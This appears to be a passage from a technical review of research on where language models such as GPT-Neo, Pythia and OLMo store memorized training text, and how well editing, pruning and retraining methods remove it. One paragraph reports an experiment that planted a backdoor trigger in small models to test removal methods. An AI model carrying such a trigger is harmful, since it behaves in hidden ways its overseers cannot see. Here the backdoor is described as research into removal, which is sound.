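For each 64-token sample from the Pile, Dentan and colleagues recorded how much every token attends to every earlier one. This gives a 64 × 64 map for each head that can be treated like an image. A line break appears as a vertical bar because many later tokens attend to it. Repeated wording appears as a diagonal line because each token attends to its counterpart in the earlier copy. Pythia 12B has 36 layers with 40 heads each, or 1,440 maps per sample, so the researchers merged the maps in each layer by taking the maximum or the average over its heads.

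They then trained small convolutional networks to assign these maps to classes. Such networks, which are common in image recognition, suit the task because they can recognize a pattern wherever it appears in the image. If the networks confuse two classes, the model's attention probably differs little between them.

Dentan and colleagues compared 54 ways of dividing the samples, half with three classes and half with four. One class always contained non-memorized text. Some rules divided the memorized samples by their number of copies, with a cut-off at 5, 50 or 1,000. Others separated out code, reconstructed text, or a broader class of text that the model could guess. This broader class includes all reconstructed text and samples whose continuation shares much of its wording with the prefix. The researchers measured this overlap with two standard scores, one for shared three-word sequences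 and one for the longest series of words that occur in the same order in both, with a threshold of 0.5 for each.

For each division, they trained eight networks on maps from each of three Pythia models (2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters), with 4,000 training samples and 2,000 test samples per class. They scored each class by its F1, which combines the share of the class's samples that the networks find with the share of samples assigned to the class that belong there. If the two shares are 90% and 80%, the F1 is 2 · 0.9 · 0.8 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 85%. They ranked the divisions by their worst class because an average can be high even when the networks fail to recognize one class. The table shows some of the results.

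| Classes besides non-memorized text | Minimum F1 | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Guessed; all others | 89.0% | 89.9% |
| Reconstructed; all others | 87.7% | 90.7% |
| More than 5 copies; all others | 80.8% | 85.1% |
| More than 50 copies; all others | 76.5% | 83.2% |
| More than 1,000 copies; all others | 69.4% | 79.5% |
| At most 50 copies; code; all others | 72.8% | 77.9% |
| Guessed; more than 5 copies; all others | 69.1% | 79.5% |
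| Recited; reconstructed; recollected | 64.7% | 79.6% |

The last row is the older division by Prashanth and colleagues, which scores worst on recollected text. Four classes are harder to tell apart than three, so Dentan and colleagues also rescaled the scores so that chance is 0% and a perfect score is 100%. On this scale, the best division into three classes gets 83.6% and the best into four gets 63.7%. They therefore proposed a division into guessed text, recalled text (memorized text that isn't guessed) and non-memorized text, which ranked first in each of the three models.

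However, the guessed class is only slightly better than the narrower reconstructed class. Its minimum F1 is just 1.3 percentage points higher, and its mean F1 is slightly lower. The results support a division between text that follows from the prompt and text that doesn't, but they leave the exact boundary uncertain.

The high score for guessed text also comes partly from how the class is defined. Text is classed as guessed based on wording that the prefix and the continuation share, and shared wording produces diagonal lines in attention maps. A network could recognize the class from these lines even if the model had memorized nothing. The class still has some use, because copying from the prompt is one way to guess a continuation. A stricter test would include repetitive text that the model had never seen in training. If the networks classed that text as guessed too, they would be detecting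 repetition rather than memorization.

### From attention patterns to layers

To find out which layers distinguish the classes, Dentan and colleagues calculated how strongly each position in a map could raise a trained network's score for the correct class, then subtracted the average of the same value for the other two classes. For example, if a position in a guessed text's map has a value of 0.6 for "guessed", 0.1 for "recalled" and 0.3 for "non-memorized", the result is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. If all three values are 0.5, the result is 0. They set negative results to zero, multiplied the rest by the attention at that position, and averaged over samples and networks.

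In Pythia 12B, guessed text stood out most in layer 5, counting from 0, where the important positions formed diagonal segments over the prefix. Dentan and colleagues interpret these segments as direct links between the prompt and the continuation, such as repeated phrases. Recalled text stood out most in the final layer, layer 35, in a band just below the main diagonal, because tokens attended to the few tokens immediately before them. The five layers below it showed similar patterns. Non-memorized text stood out most in the middle layers.

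Dentan and colleagues use this to explain the conflict. In their explanation, lower layers handle simple dependencies between the prompt and the continuation, so they stand out in samples with a lot of guessable text. By their count, code snippets make up 54% of the dataset that Stoehr and colleagues used for GPT-Neo. Upper layers, they suggest, fill in recalled text from the words just before it. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that many recited tokens depend on recent words rather than on the prompt. The bypass in upper layers removes these short connections, which would explain why it disrupts recitation but leaves most other abilities intact.

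But the maps show which attention patterns distinguish one class from the others, not which ones the model needs to recite. If the lower layers help to recognize every kind of passage in the same way, their patterns cannot help a network separate the classes, and those layers will hardly appear on the map. Similarly, the middle layers could be essential for recalled text even if their patterns don't distinguish it from the other classes. Dentan and colleagues conclude that the middle layers contribute little to recalling such text. Yet when Menta and colleagues bypassed either of the two middle quarters of a model, exact reproduction nearly vanished. General damage to the model may account for some of that loss, but the result is hard to reconcile with Dentan and colleagues' conclusion.

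### Does the kind of text explain the conflict?

The explanation works best for GPT-Neo 125M, where the sample contains a lot of code and part of some continuations can be guessed from the prompt. It does not explain the Pythia results of Eichin and colleagues, whose filter against code and repetition should have removed most guessable samples. In those results, the lower layers still stood out for both recited and recollected text. Dentan and colleagues studied the same model family and found recalled text most distinctive in the upper layers. Differences between the samples may contribute to the disagreement but can't fully explain it.

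The studies also measured different things. Gradients measure sensitivity, the attention maps show where attention differs between kinds of text, and the bypass shows what fails without information from other positions. Eichin and colleagues considered all the weights in a layer, including the MLP, while the other two studies considered only attention. A lower layer could therefore have the largest gradient and be necessary for recitation, but not stand out on an attention map because the model uses it the same way for all text.

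Lower and upper layers might also contribute to different stages of recall. In the idiom experiments by Haviv and colleagues, early layers moved the memorized word towards the top of the ranking and upper layers then raised its probability. Without attention in an upper layer, a model might still retrieve the right word but no longer give it enough probability to reproduce 50 tokens without a mistake. This would fit the rise in completion entropy and the drop in confidence on memorized text that Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro saw after pruning heads, although they removed heads from many layers at once.

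Dentan and colleagues suggest applying the bypass separately to each kind of memorized text, which would be a good way to test these explanations. Researchers could take a single Pythia model, sort its memorized passages into guessed and recalled ones, and add unseen passages that the model predicts equally well. At each layer, they would measure the gradient on every passage, bypass the attention, and record the probability and rank of each correct token given the true text before it.

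If the kind of text explains the conflict, then after subtracting the damage to the unseen text, bypassing lower layers should mainly hurt guessed passages and bypassing upper layers should mainly hurt recalled ones. If the stages of recall explain it, both kinds of passage should be affected in the same way. Bypassing a lower layer should push the correct token far down the ranking, while bypassing an upper layer should leave it near the top with a lower probability. If the gradients still point to lower layers for passages where only bypassing upper layers has a selective effect, the choice of measure must be at least part of the cause.

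The answer may not apply to other forms of memorization. Dankers and Titov found in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* that even within text classification, the layers involved depend on the task.

### Is rarely repeated text memorized differently?

Dentan and colleagues also dispute that models have a distinct way of memorizing rare text. The networks often misclassified recollected samples, so the researchers argue that these samples belong with either guessed or duplicated text, and that memorization from a few copies may be an illusion. They see no meaningful difference in attention between a random string planted in the training data and a software licence with 1,000 copies, though they don't report testing planted strings separately.

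This seems too strong, given their own scores. If attention to rare and duplicated text did not differ at all, a network could only separate the samples by chance, and because the test classes are equally large, the lower of the two F1 scores could not exceed 50%. With a simple split at five copies, the lower score was 80.8%. That figure may be inflated, because guessable text could be more common among rare samples. But when Dentan and colleagues put guessed text in its own class and split the rest at five copies, the lowest score was still 69.1%.

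The attention maps therefore contain information about the number of copies, even for text that isn't guessed. The score also falls steadily as the cut-off rises from 5 to 1,000 copies, so the networks separate the rarest texts from the rest more easily than they separate the most frequent ones. The networks could be detecting differences in genre or layout rather than a distinct mechanism, since text with many copies includes licences and standard notices, while rare text may be more varied. The results still show that the two groups overlap without being identical, and that the low rank of the older division is weak evidence against a distinction.

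Eichin and colleagues, by contrast, found clear differences during training. In Pythia, updates from other data kept eroding recited text in the lower layers but hardly affected recollected text. These differences can exist even if the finished model attends to both kinds of text in the same way. The model might use the same heads to find the relevant context for two passages, but store their wording in MLP weights that other training data change to different degrees. Attention maps would not show that difference, so the two studies contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest.

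Errors in counting copies complicate both results. Eichin and colleagues grouped sequences by how many times the exact 32-token continuation occurs in the deduplicated Pile. If a passage has three exact copies and 100 versions that differ only in a date within the continuation, this method counts three. Huang and colleagues found variants of seemingly rare text, and their models retained little from a single exposure, so some recollected sequences are probably duplicated text with a misleadingly low count.

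Such errors are unlikely to have produced the difference that Eichin and colleagues observed. If the recollected group contains hidden duplicates that behave like recited text, the two groups should look more alike, and the true difference would be larger than the measured one. Near copies could also enlarge the measured difference by strengthening a passage whenever they appear among the other training data. But the simulated batches had 1,024 examples and the deduplicated Pile has roughly 100 million, so the chance that a batch includes one of 100 near copies is about 0.1%. A typical batch would include one only if the passage had around 100,000 variants, which is conceivable for a common web template but not for most text.

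With only 32 sequences in each group, a few unusual templates could still affect the averages. Recounting the copies to include those with small differences would show how many of the recollected sequences are really rare. This also matters for privacy, because if nearly all of them have close variants, developers could prevent much of this memorization by removing near copies from the training data. If many are truly rare, removing duplicates would leave them in place, and according to Eichin and colleagues, further training also erodes these memorized texts least.

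## Does changing the located weights remove the memorized text?

If certain weights hold the newsletter passage, changing them should remove it from GPT-Neo. But a model can stop reciting a passage for many reasons, so a failed recitation is weak evidence without comparisons. Changing the same number of weights elsewhere shows whether the choice of weights mattered. Testing the model on other text, including some that is as easy for it to predict as the passage, shows whether the change did general damage. Experimenters also need to try different prompts, because a model that fails to recite the passage from one prompt may succeed with another.

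An edit can pass all these checks and still miss the place where the model stores the text. The layers of a transformer add their outputs to the residual stream, so one layer can cancel what another contributes. Suppose the memorized word leads the best alternative by 2 points, and layer 2 adds 3 points to that lead. An edit to layer 9 that reduces the lead by 4 points stops the model from reciting the text, even though layer 2 still adds its 3 points.

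### Editing facts in unexpected layers

Something similar seems to happen with facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared the layers where a method locates a fact with the layers where an edit can change it, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers.

Causal tracing, a form of activation patching, is a method for locating a fact in a model. It adds noise to the vectors for the subject of a prompt, such as "The Space Needle" in a sentence about its city. In one example, this cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. It then copies MLP states from a few neighbouring layers of the undisturbed run into the noisy one and measures the share of the lost probability that returns, called the tracing effect. If the probability rises to 0.5, the tracing effect is (0.5 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001), or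 54%.

The edits used ROME, which alters one MLP matrix so that the model gives a chosen false answer. At layer 6, the usual choice for this model, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to rewrite (correlation −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

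A ceiling effect accounts for part of this result. In every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, ROME achieved more than 96% of the possible improvement on average, so tracing had little variation left to explain. But they found similar results with three other editing methods and with other goals, including erasing a fact instead of replacing it. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variance.

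They suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so, which would let an edit in one layer override information from another. They still think tracing shows where the model carries information as it processes a prompt, but that need not be the best place to intervene. Their numbers may not apply to memorized text, since reciting a paragraph takes far more than one correct word, but a successful edit still supports a claimed location only if similar edits elsewhere do worse.

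### Ten steps on 0.1% of GPT-Neo's weights

Stoehr and colleagues made this comparison in GPT-Neo 125M, citing the question Hase and colleagues had raised. They computed the gradient of their contrastive objective, which raises the loss on a memorized paragraph and penalizes changes on control paragraphs. They froze all but the 0.1% of weights with the largest absolute gradients, then took ten steps with Adam, a standard optimizer. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with all weights free to change and with only a random 0.1% free to change.

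Excluding the embeddings and bias terms left about 85 million eligible weights, so the 0.1% selected for one paragraph is about 85,000 weights. A 50-token continuation from a vocabulary of about 50,000 contains at most 781 bits of information, so there are more than 100 selected weights per bit.

The exact match on a memorized paragraph starts at 50 and should fall to 0. For the controls, Stoehr and colleagues compared the edited model's output with the original model's output, so the exact match also starts at 50 but should stay there. Changing only the high-gradient weights lowered the score on memorized paragraphs the most and the score on controls the least. Changing all weights did worse on both counts, and changing a random 0.1% did not work at all. Stoehr and colleagues plot these results without giving exact values, and say it was difficult to remove memorized paragraphs without affecting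 the controls.

The failure of the random weights is less informative than it looks, because moving high-gradient weights raises the loss more on any text, memorized or not. A weight's gradient measures how much the loss changes when that weight moves, and Adam moves each weight by roughly the same distance per step, whatever the size of its gradient. A step of size s therefore raises the loss on the paragraph by approximately s times the sum of the absolute gradients of the weights that can move. Suppose a model has 1,000 weights, one with a gradient of 1 and the rest with 0.01. Moving the top 0.1%, a single weight, raises the loss by s, while moving one weight at random will almost always raise it by only 0.01s.

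A stricter control would change weights that have equally large gradients on a different memorized paragraph. If that erased the first paragraph just as well, the weights originally selected would include ones that matter for recitation in general.

Changing all the weights worked less well in GPT-Neo than changing a few, although the same approximation predicts the opposite. In the example, moving all 1,000 weights raises the loss by about 11s. One possible reason is that Adam also moves the many weights with tiny gradients. Each contributes little to forgetting the paragraph, but together they can change the controls, and from the second step on the penalty opposes those changes. Restricting the edit to a few weights avoids much of this. The result shows that a sparse edit can be more precise than a full one, but part of the advantage may come from the optimizer.

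The control score may also exaggerate how hard it is to spare the controls. A model's first choice of word usually has a smaller lead over the alternatives on ordinary text than on memorized text, so a small disturbance can replace one reasonable word with another. The exact-match score then drops sharply, even if the new text is just as good.

### Why rewriting is harder than erasing

Stoehr and colleagues also tried to replace a memorized paragraph with a different one. As the replacement, they used what GPT-Neo writes after they change one important token in the prefix. They minimized

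NLL(replacement; θ) + D_KL(controls; θ, θ₀),

which makes the new continuation more likely and again protects the controls. Changing the top 0.1% of weights worked about as well as changing all of them, but both did worse than in the erasing experiment.

This is expected from how exact match works. Suppose an edit leaves each of the 50 original tokens with a 90% chance of being the model's first choice, independently of the others. The average exact match falls from 50 to about 9, and the model completes the whole passage only 0.5% of the time, so the edit appears to have erased the passage. Suppose another edit gives each replacement token a 90% chance of becoming the first choice. The model will produce the whole replacement only 0.5% of the time, so this edit appears to have failed, although it was equally effective on each token.

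Erasing also succeeds if the model produces anything except the original text, while rewriting succeeds only if it produces one specific replacement. The difference in difficulty is therefore not evidence of where or how firmly GPT-Neo stores the text.

A model can still output most of a memorized passage after a successful rewrite. The replacement for the sign-up notice from *The Nation* differs from the original mainly in its first token, so a model that reproduced the replacement perfectly would have an exact match of 0 with the original but still output nearly all of the original text.

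### Zeroing influential weights in Pythia

Eichin and colleagues chose weights by their role during training. Their method divides each simulated update into contributions from individual weights to estimate how much each weight helped lower the loss on a passage when the model trained on it. They added up these contributions over their 64 memorized sequences and all checkpoints up to a chosen step. They then set the most helpful weights to zero in the final model. Replacing them with the average of their group worked about as well.

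With scores from the first 2,000 steps, zeroing a fraction of 0.0002 of the eligible weights brought the number of extractable sequences in the 1-billion-parameter model close to zero. With scores that included later training, a fraction of 0.00002 was enough. They write of a "top-K%" set, but these numbers are fractions and not percentages. Their appendix describes a similar setting, 4 × 10⁻⁵, as a fraction of the parameters. The model has about 806 million weights outside its embedding tables, which gives these approximate counts:

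| Scores include training up to | Fraction zeroed | Percentage | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2,000 | 0.0002 | 0.02% | 160,000 |
| Later steps | 0.00002 | 0.002% | 16,000 |

If the numbers were percentages, the counts would be only 1,600 and 160.

The largest interventions broke the model. The smaller ones changed the loss on the control sequences by less than 0.1, which raises perplexity by at most about 11%. Zeroing the single attention head did more than twice as much damage as these smaller interventions.

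Removing a certain number of weights stopped recitation and left the control loss largely intact at every model size tested, up to 2.8 billion parameters, whereas the search for a single head had already failed at 1.4 billion. A set of weights can cover several heads and MLP layers at once, so backups matter less.

The method failed when it included the embeddings. Memorized text produces especially large updates to the embeddings, so embedding weights made up most of the ranking. When Eichin and colleagues zeroed more and more of these weights, recitation and ordinary prediction broke down together. A token has the same embedding everywhere, so damaging it affects every text that contains the token. They conclude that the large updates are an artifact of training and not a causal part of memorization.

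The ablation may have disabled a shared mechanism for recalling text, which forms early in training and which the model then uses for passages it learns later. This explanation fits the results at least as well as that of Eichin and colleagues, who regard the ablation as causal evidence that they found the location of the memories. They chose one set of weights for all 64 sequences together, and most of these weights are in attention layers, although MLP layers contributed most to learning recited text. They could also find weights whose ablation stops recitation in the finished model using scores from only the first 2,000 of Pythia's 143,000 training steps, when the model could probably recite few of the sequences.

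Testing memorized sequences that played no part in choosing the weights could distinguish between the two readings. If the model can no longer recite those sequences either, the weights belong to a general mechanism; if it still can, the weights are more likely to hold something specific to the 64 sequences. Eichin and colleagues report results only for the sequences they used to choose the weights. They name random masks of the same size as a baseline but do not discuss how these performed, and they say the effects on other predictions remain unclear.

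### The same passages under other prompts

None of these experiments tested whether the model could still produce the text from a different prompt. Huang and colleagues tested this in GPT-Neo 125M, applying three methods to memorized passages with 50-token prefixes and continuations. Two methods came from Stoehr and colleagues: gradient ascent, which changes all weights, and sparse fine-tuning, which changes 0.1% of them. The third switches off 0.1% of the neurons, using Chang and colleagues' published code.

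For each passage, they generated about 1,000 altered prompts. Some began later in the passage, and others extended up to 20 tokens into the continuation. In the rest, they replaced one word at a time with similar words suggested by ChatGPT. The table shows the average number of tokens that the edited models reproduced. For the altered prompts, the average uses the highest count for each passage.

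| Method | Original prompt | Shifted prompts | Similar words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 19 | 35 | 31 |
| Sparse fine-tuning | 23 | 36 | 34 |
| Neuron pruning | 4 | 14 | 11 |

After gradient ascent or sparse fine-tuning, the model could still reproduce 22% of the passages in full with the original prompt, and 56% with the altered prompts. Even the 22% is remarkable, since the edits were supposed to work on the original prompts. With the settings that Huang and colleagues used, Adam moves each weight by only about 0.0001 over ten steps, so the edit is small.

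Taking the best of 1,000 attempts overstates how well a typical altered prompt works. The extended prompts also contain part of the continuation, but the prompts with similar words contain none of it and still recovered 11 or 12 more tokens after the two fine-tuning methods.

Gradient ascent disrupted one step in the model's recall of a court notice about unpublished opinions but left the later steps intact. The edited model began the continuation correctly, then went wrong partway through the number of a court rule. When Huang and colleagues extended the prompt past that point, the model produced the rest exactly.

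The other example is a long hash, a string of digits and letters with no pattern. The edited model got it wrong after the original prompt. When Huang and colleagues cut a few characters from the start of the prompt, the model wrote the remaining 56 characters correctly. Each character has 16 possible values, so the chance of guessing them all is 1 in 16⁵⁶. The model couldn't have worked out the string from knowledge of English or code, and the string wasn't in the prompt, so it must still have been in the weights.

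Neuron pruning resisted the altered prompts better, but it often made the model repeat itself. It also lowered accuracy on the tokens of other memorized sequences by about 9 percentage points, compared with 25 points on the target. Huang and colleagues conclude that removing memorized text without harming the model will be very difficult, because recitation depends on general language abilities. These particular edits failed to remove the text in their tests, but a stronger or better-aimed edit might do more.

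### Comparing removal methods

Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2024) compared 17 methods in *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models*, using small models they had trained on planted sequences. Three methods act during training, three train the finished model further, and eleven switch off neurons or individual weights. The researchers then applied eight of those eleven to Pythia, using memorized passages from Chang and colleagues. The table shows some of the results for the final checkpoints.

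| Method | 2.8B: recited | 2.8B: perplexity | 6.9B: recited | 6.9B: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 53.5% | 21.98 | 89.3% | 19.46 |
| Slimming (neurons) | 31.9% | 23.22 | 58.0% | 20.14 |
| Hard Concrete (neurons) | 8.7% | 31.75 | 13.7% | 26.98 |
| Largest gradients, chosen within each layer | 6.9% | 35.49 | 6.1% | 33.06 |
| Largest gradients, chosen across all layers | 5.0% | 48.00 | 4.6% | 38.69 |
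| BalancedSubnet (weights) | 9.1% | 23.02 | 6.5% | 22.73 |

The two gradient methods are the most relevant to the GPT-Neo results because they also select weights by the size of their gradients on memorized text, though they set these weights to zero instead of adjusting them. They removed most of the recitation, but in the smaller model they raised perplexity by 61% when selecting weights within each layer and more than doubled it when selecting across all layers. BalancedSubnet removed nearly as much recitation and raised perplexity by only 5%. In the larger model, BalancedSubnet raised perplexity by 17%, compared with 70% and 99% for the gradient methods.

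BalancedSubnet trains its mask with a penalty for removing weights the model needs for other text. The comparison suggests that weights with large gradients on memorized text are often important for ordinary text too. Gradient size therefore helps identify weights that will disturb recitation if changed, but it does not reliably identify which weights serve only recitation. This fits the calculation showing that the contrastive objective cannot distinguish the two at its first step.

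Whether a method worked on the small models depended heavily on what they had memorized. Sakarvadia and colleagues planted noise (slightly altered copies of training sequences) in one test and a backdoor (a trigger that makes the model repeat one fixed token) in another. In a four-layer language model, all five neuron methods eliminated the noise, but none affected the backdoor. BalancedSubnet eliminated both, but it raised perplexity from 63.15 to 71.86 in the backdoor test.

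Further training can remove memorized text without anyone identifying the weights that held it, which is the most awkward result for using removal as a test of location. Sakarvadia and colleagues trained the four-layer language model for five more epochs on data without the planted sequences. Recitation fell to zero for both noise and backdoors, and perplexity improved. This took about an hour, compared with a minute and a half for BalancedSubnet on the noise, so they consider it too slow for practical use.

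### Changing what neurons write

Switching off a neuron removes everything it contributes, including what the model uses to predict other texts. In *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) instead keep the neuron active and change what it adds to the residual stream. In the notation used earlier for MLP layers, they edit the value and leave the key unchanged.

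Their method picks a position in the memorized continuation and looks for MLP layers that push strongly towards the correct token there. Within those layers, it selects neurons whose contribution is closest to the whole residual stream and whose value has a strong effect on that token. It then changes each value vector v so that the token's score falls while the scores of all other tokens change as little as possible. If U is the matrix that turns vectors into token scores, u is its column for the token, and δ is the change requested in that score, the least-squares solution is

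Δv = δ · (U · Uᵀ)⁻¹ · u.

The edit cannot fully achieve the requested change, because the model has many more tokens than its vectors have entries. It achieves the fraction

c = uᵀ · (U · Uᵀ)⁻¹ · u.

Across the vocabulary, these fractions add up to the number of entries in a vector. OLMo-7B, the main test model, has about 50,000 tokens and vectors with 4,096 entries, so the average fraction is about 0.08. To compensate for such small fractions, the method sets a target contribution 20 times as large as the original, in the opposite direction. This multiplies a neuron's original push towards the token by 1 − 21c, where c is the token's fraction. A push of 1 point becomes −3.2 if c is 0.2, but only shrinks to 0.58 if c is 0.02.

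They tested the method on 634 passages from OLMo-7B's training data, with continuations of 20 tokens. They started with 6,831 candidates for which the model predicted many of the tokens correctly when given the true text before each one, and kept the roughly 9% that it reproduced closely when generating by itself. The main version of the method repeatedly picks the position where an edit is expected to give the most suppression for its size, and makes at most 5 or 20 changes to value vectors per passage. They compared it with REVS, an earlier method that also edits value vectors.

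After each edit, they generated 21 continuations using greedy decoding, beam search (which tracks several candidate texts at once) and random sampling. They counted a passage as recovered if any continuation came close to the original. The last column shows how often an edited model failed in other contexts where it had correctly produced the same tokens before the edit.

| Method | Average changes per passage | Recovered by greedy decoding | Recovered by any of 21 outputs | Same tokens lost elsewhere |
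|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output vector editing, limit 5 | 5 | 14.5% | 24.5% | 19.3% |
| Output vector editing, limit 20 | 19 | 1.1% | 2.1% | 53.3% |
| REVS | 376 | 12.6% | 32.0% | 4.1% |

REVS looks slightly better than the five-change version when tested only with greedy decoding, but worse under stronger attempts to recover the text. The strongest edits stop nearly all recitation but disrupt more than half of the other uses of the same tokens. This damage barely shows up on standard benchmarks. With a limit of 5, scores on three tasks changed by less than 0.4 percentage points after a single edit.

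The edits damage the model more as they accumulate. After 50 passages, the five-change version had raised perplexity by an average of 1.30 from a baseline of 16.59. After 100, the average increase was 52.88, with individual increases ranging from 1.51 to 107.65 depending on the order of the same 100 edits. REVS raised perplexity by only 2.10 after 100 passages. It also suppressed recitation better than output vector editing in the three other models that Hakimi and colleagues tested: OLMo-1B, SmolLM-360M and Llama2-7B.

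Editing random neurons was much less effective, so the search does find useful neurons, but they are ones that write a token to the output. Between 84 and 91% of the changes in OLMo-7B fell in the last eight layers, as expected from a method that looks for a direct push towards a token. These neurons could just be passing on a word that earlier layers had retrieved.

Success also depended on the fraction c, which is determined only by the token and the output matrix and would be the same if the model had never seen the passage. In a version that edits only one position, all 28 passages with a typical c below 0.05 remained recoverable, compared with 43% of those with a typical c of at least 0.2. A failed edit may therefore mean only that the chosen token is hard to suppress. Hakimi and colleagues say explicitly that they reduce reproduction and do not claim to remove the underlying information.

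### Giving memorized text a known place

Another approach is to decide during training where the model should store repeated text. Maini and colleagues did this for image classifiers by giving each image a few neurons of its own and deleting them afterwards. Sakarvadia and colleagues tried this on small language models. It removed the planted text, but perplexity became infinite, and accuracy in a model trained on number sequences fell from 97% to about 42%. Perhaps the deleted weights had learned so much that the remaining shared weights were not enough by themselves.

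*Memorization Sinks* (2025) describes a variant in which texts share a pool of special neurons, called sinks. Most neurons are active on every text, but an identifier attached to each sequence determines which sinks are active. A repeated sequence therefore always activates the same sinks, and a different sequence activates another combination. After training, all the sinks are switched off and the other neurons are kept.

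The design uses forgetting to separate the two, similar to the erosion of recited text that Eichin and colleagues found in Pythia. Training on other texts can overwrite what the shared neurons store about a passage. A sink changes only when a text activates it, so its contribution lasts longer and builds up as the passage is repeated.

The share of sinks that each text activates is therefore critical. Suppose there are 1,000 sinks. If each text activates 10% of them, two unrelated texts have about 10 sinks in common, and a given sink changes on one text in ten. If each text activates half of them, two unrelated texts have about 250 in common and a given sink changes on half of the texts, so the protection is much weaker. In experiments on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, isolation broke down when the share was too high, which *Memorization Sinks* attributes to insufficient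 protection from forgetting.

With suitable settings, the method worked in small models of several sizes. The loss on repeated sequences stayed comparably high, whereas it fell almost to zero in a normally trained model. However, the developer has to recognize repetitions so that each copy gets the same identifier. When half of the identifiers were inconsistent, the method isolated memorization less effectively. Web boilerplate would be difficult because its copies often differ in a date or a name and appear in otherwise unrelated documents.

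Because the developer knows the sinks in advance, switching them off is a much clearer test than searching a finished model for where text is stored. If the model stops reciting the text but keeps its other abilities, the shared neurons alone are not enough to reproduce it. The result shows that training can concentrate memorized text in chosen neurons when a model is built for this purpose, but it provides little evidence about whether this happened in GPT-Neo or Pythia, which were not built that way.

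### What would count as proof of storage?

If changing the located weights stops a model from reciting a passage, either the recitation depended on those weights or the change overrode whatever produced the text. Zeroing weights in Pythia is evidence of dependence because it adds nothing new to the model. Fine-tuning and output vector editing are weaker evidence because both can suppress a passage by changing weights that had no part in storing it.

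If the hash returns under another prompt, that proves the information survived the edit. The return of a few words of ordinary prose is weaker evidence, because the model may fill some gaps from general knowledge. Neither result shows that the text is spread across the network, since the edit may have blocked one route to a compact store without changing the store.

A stronger test would exchange weights between two models that differ only in whether they trained on a passage. Huang and colleagues built such pairs but exchanged internal states. One could copy the located weights from the model trained on the passage into the other model. If the second model then recited the passage, those weights would be enough to produce it. Copying in the other direction would show whether the first model can recite the passage without them. This would do less incidental damage than zeroing the weights,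 because each would take its value from the model trained without the passage. A fair control would be to copy a different set of weights that changed just as much in training.

Nguyen and colleagues came close to this when they combined the attention and MLP weights of small transformers from different points in training. Nobody has a version of GPT-Neo 125M trained on the same data without the newsletter passage, but researchers could train a copy of the model on a new passage and test whether the weights with the largest gradients store it.
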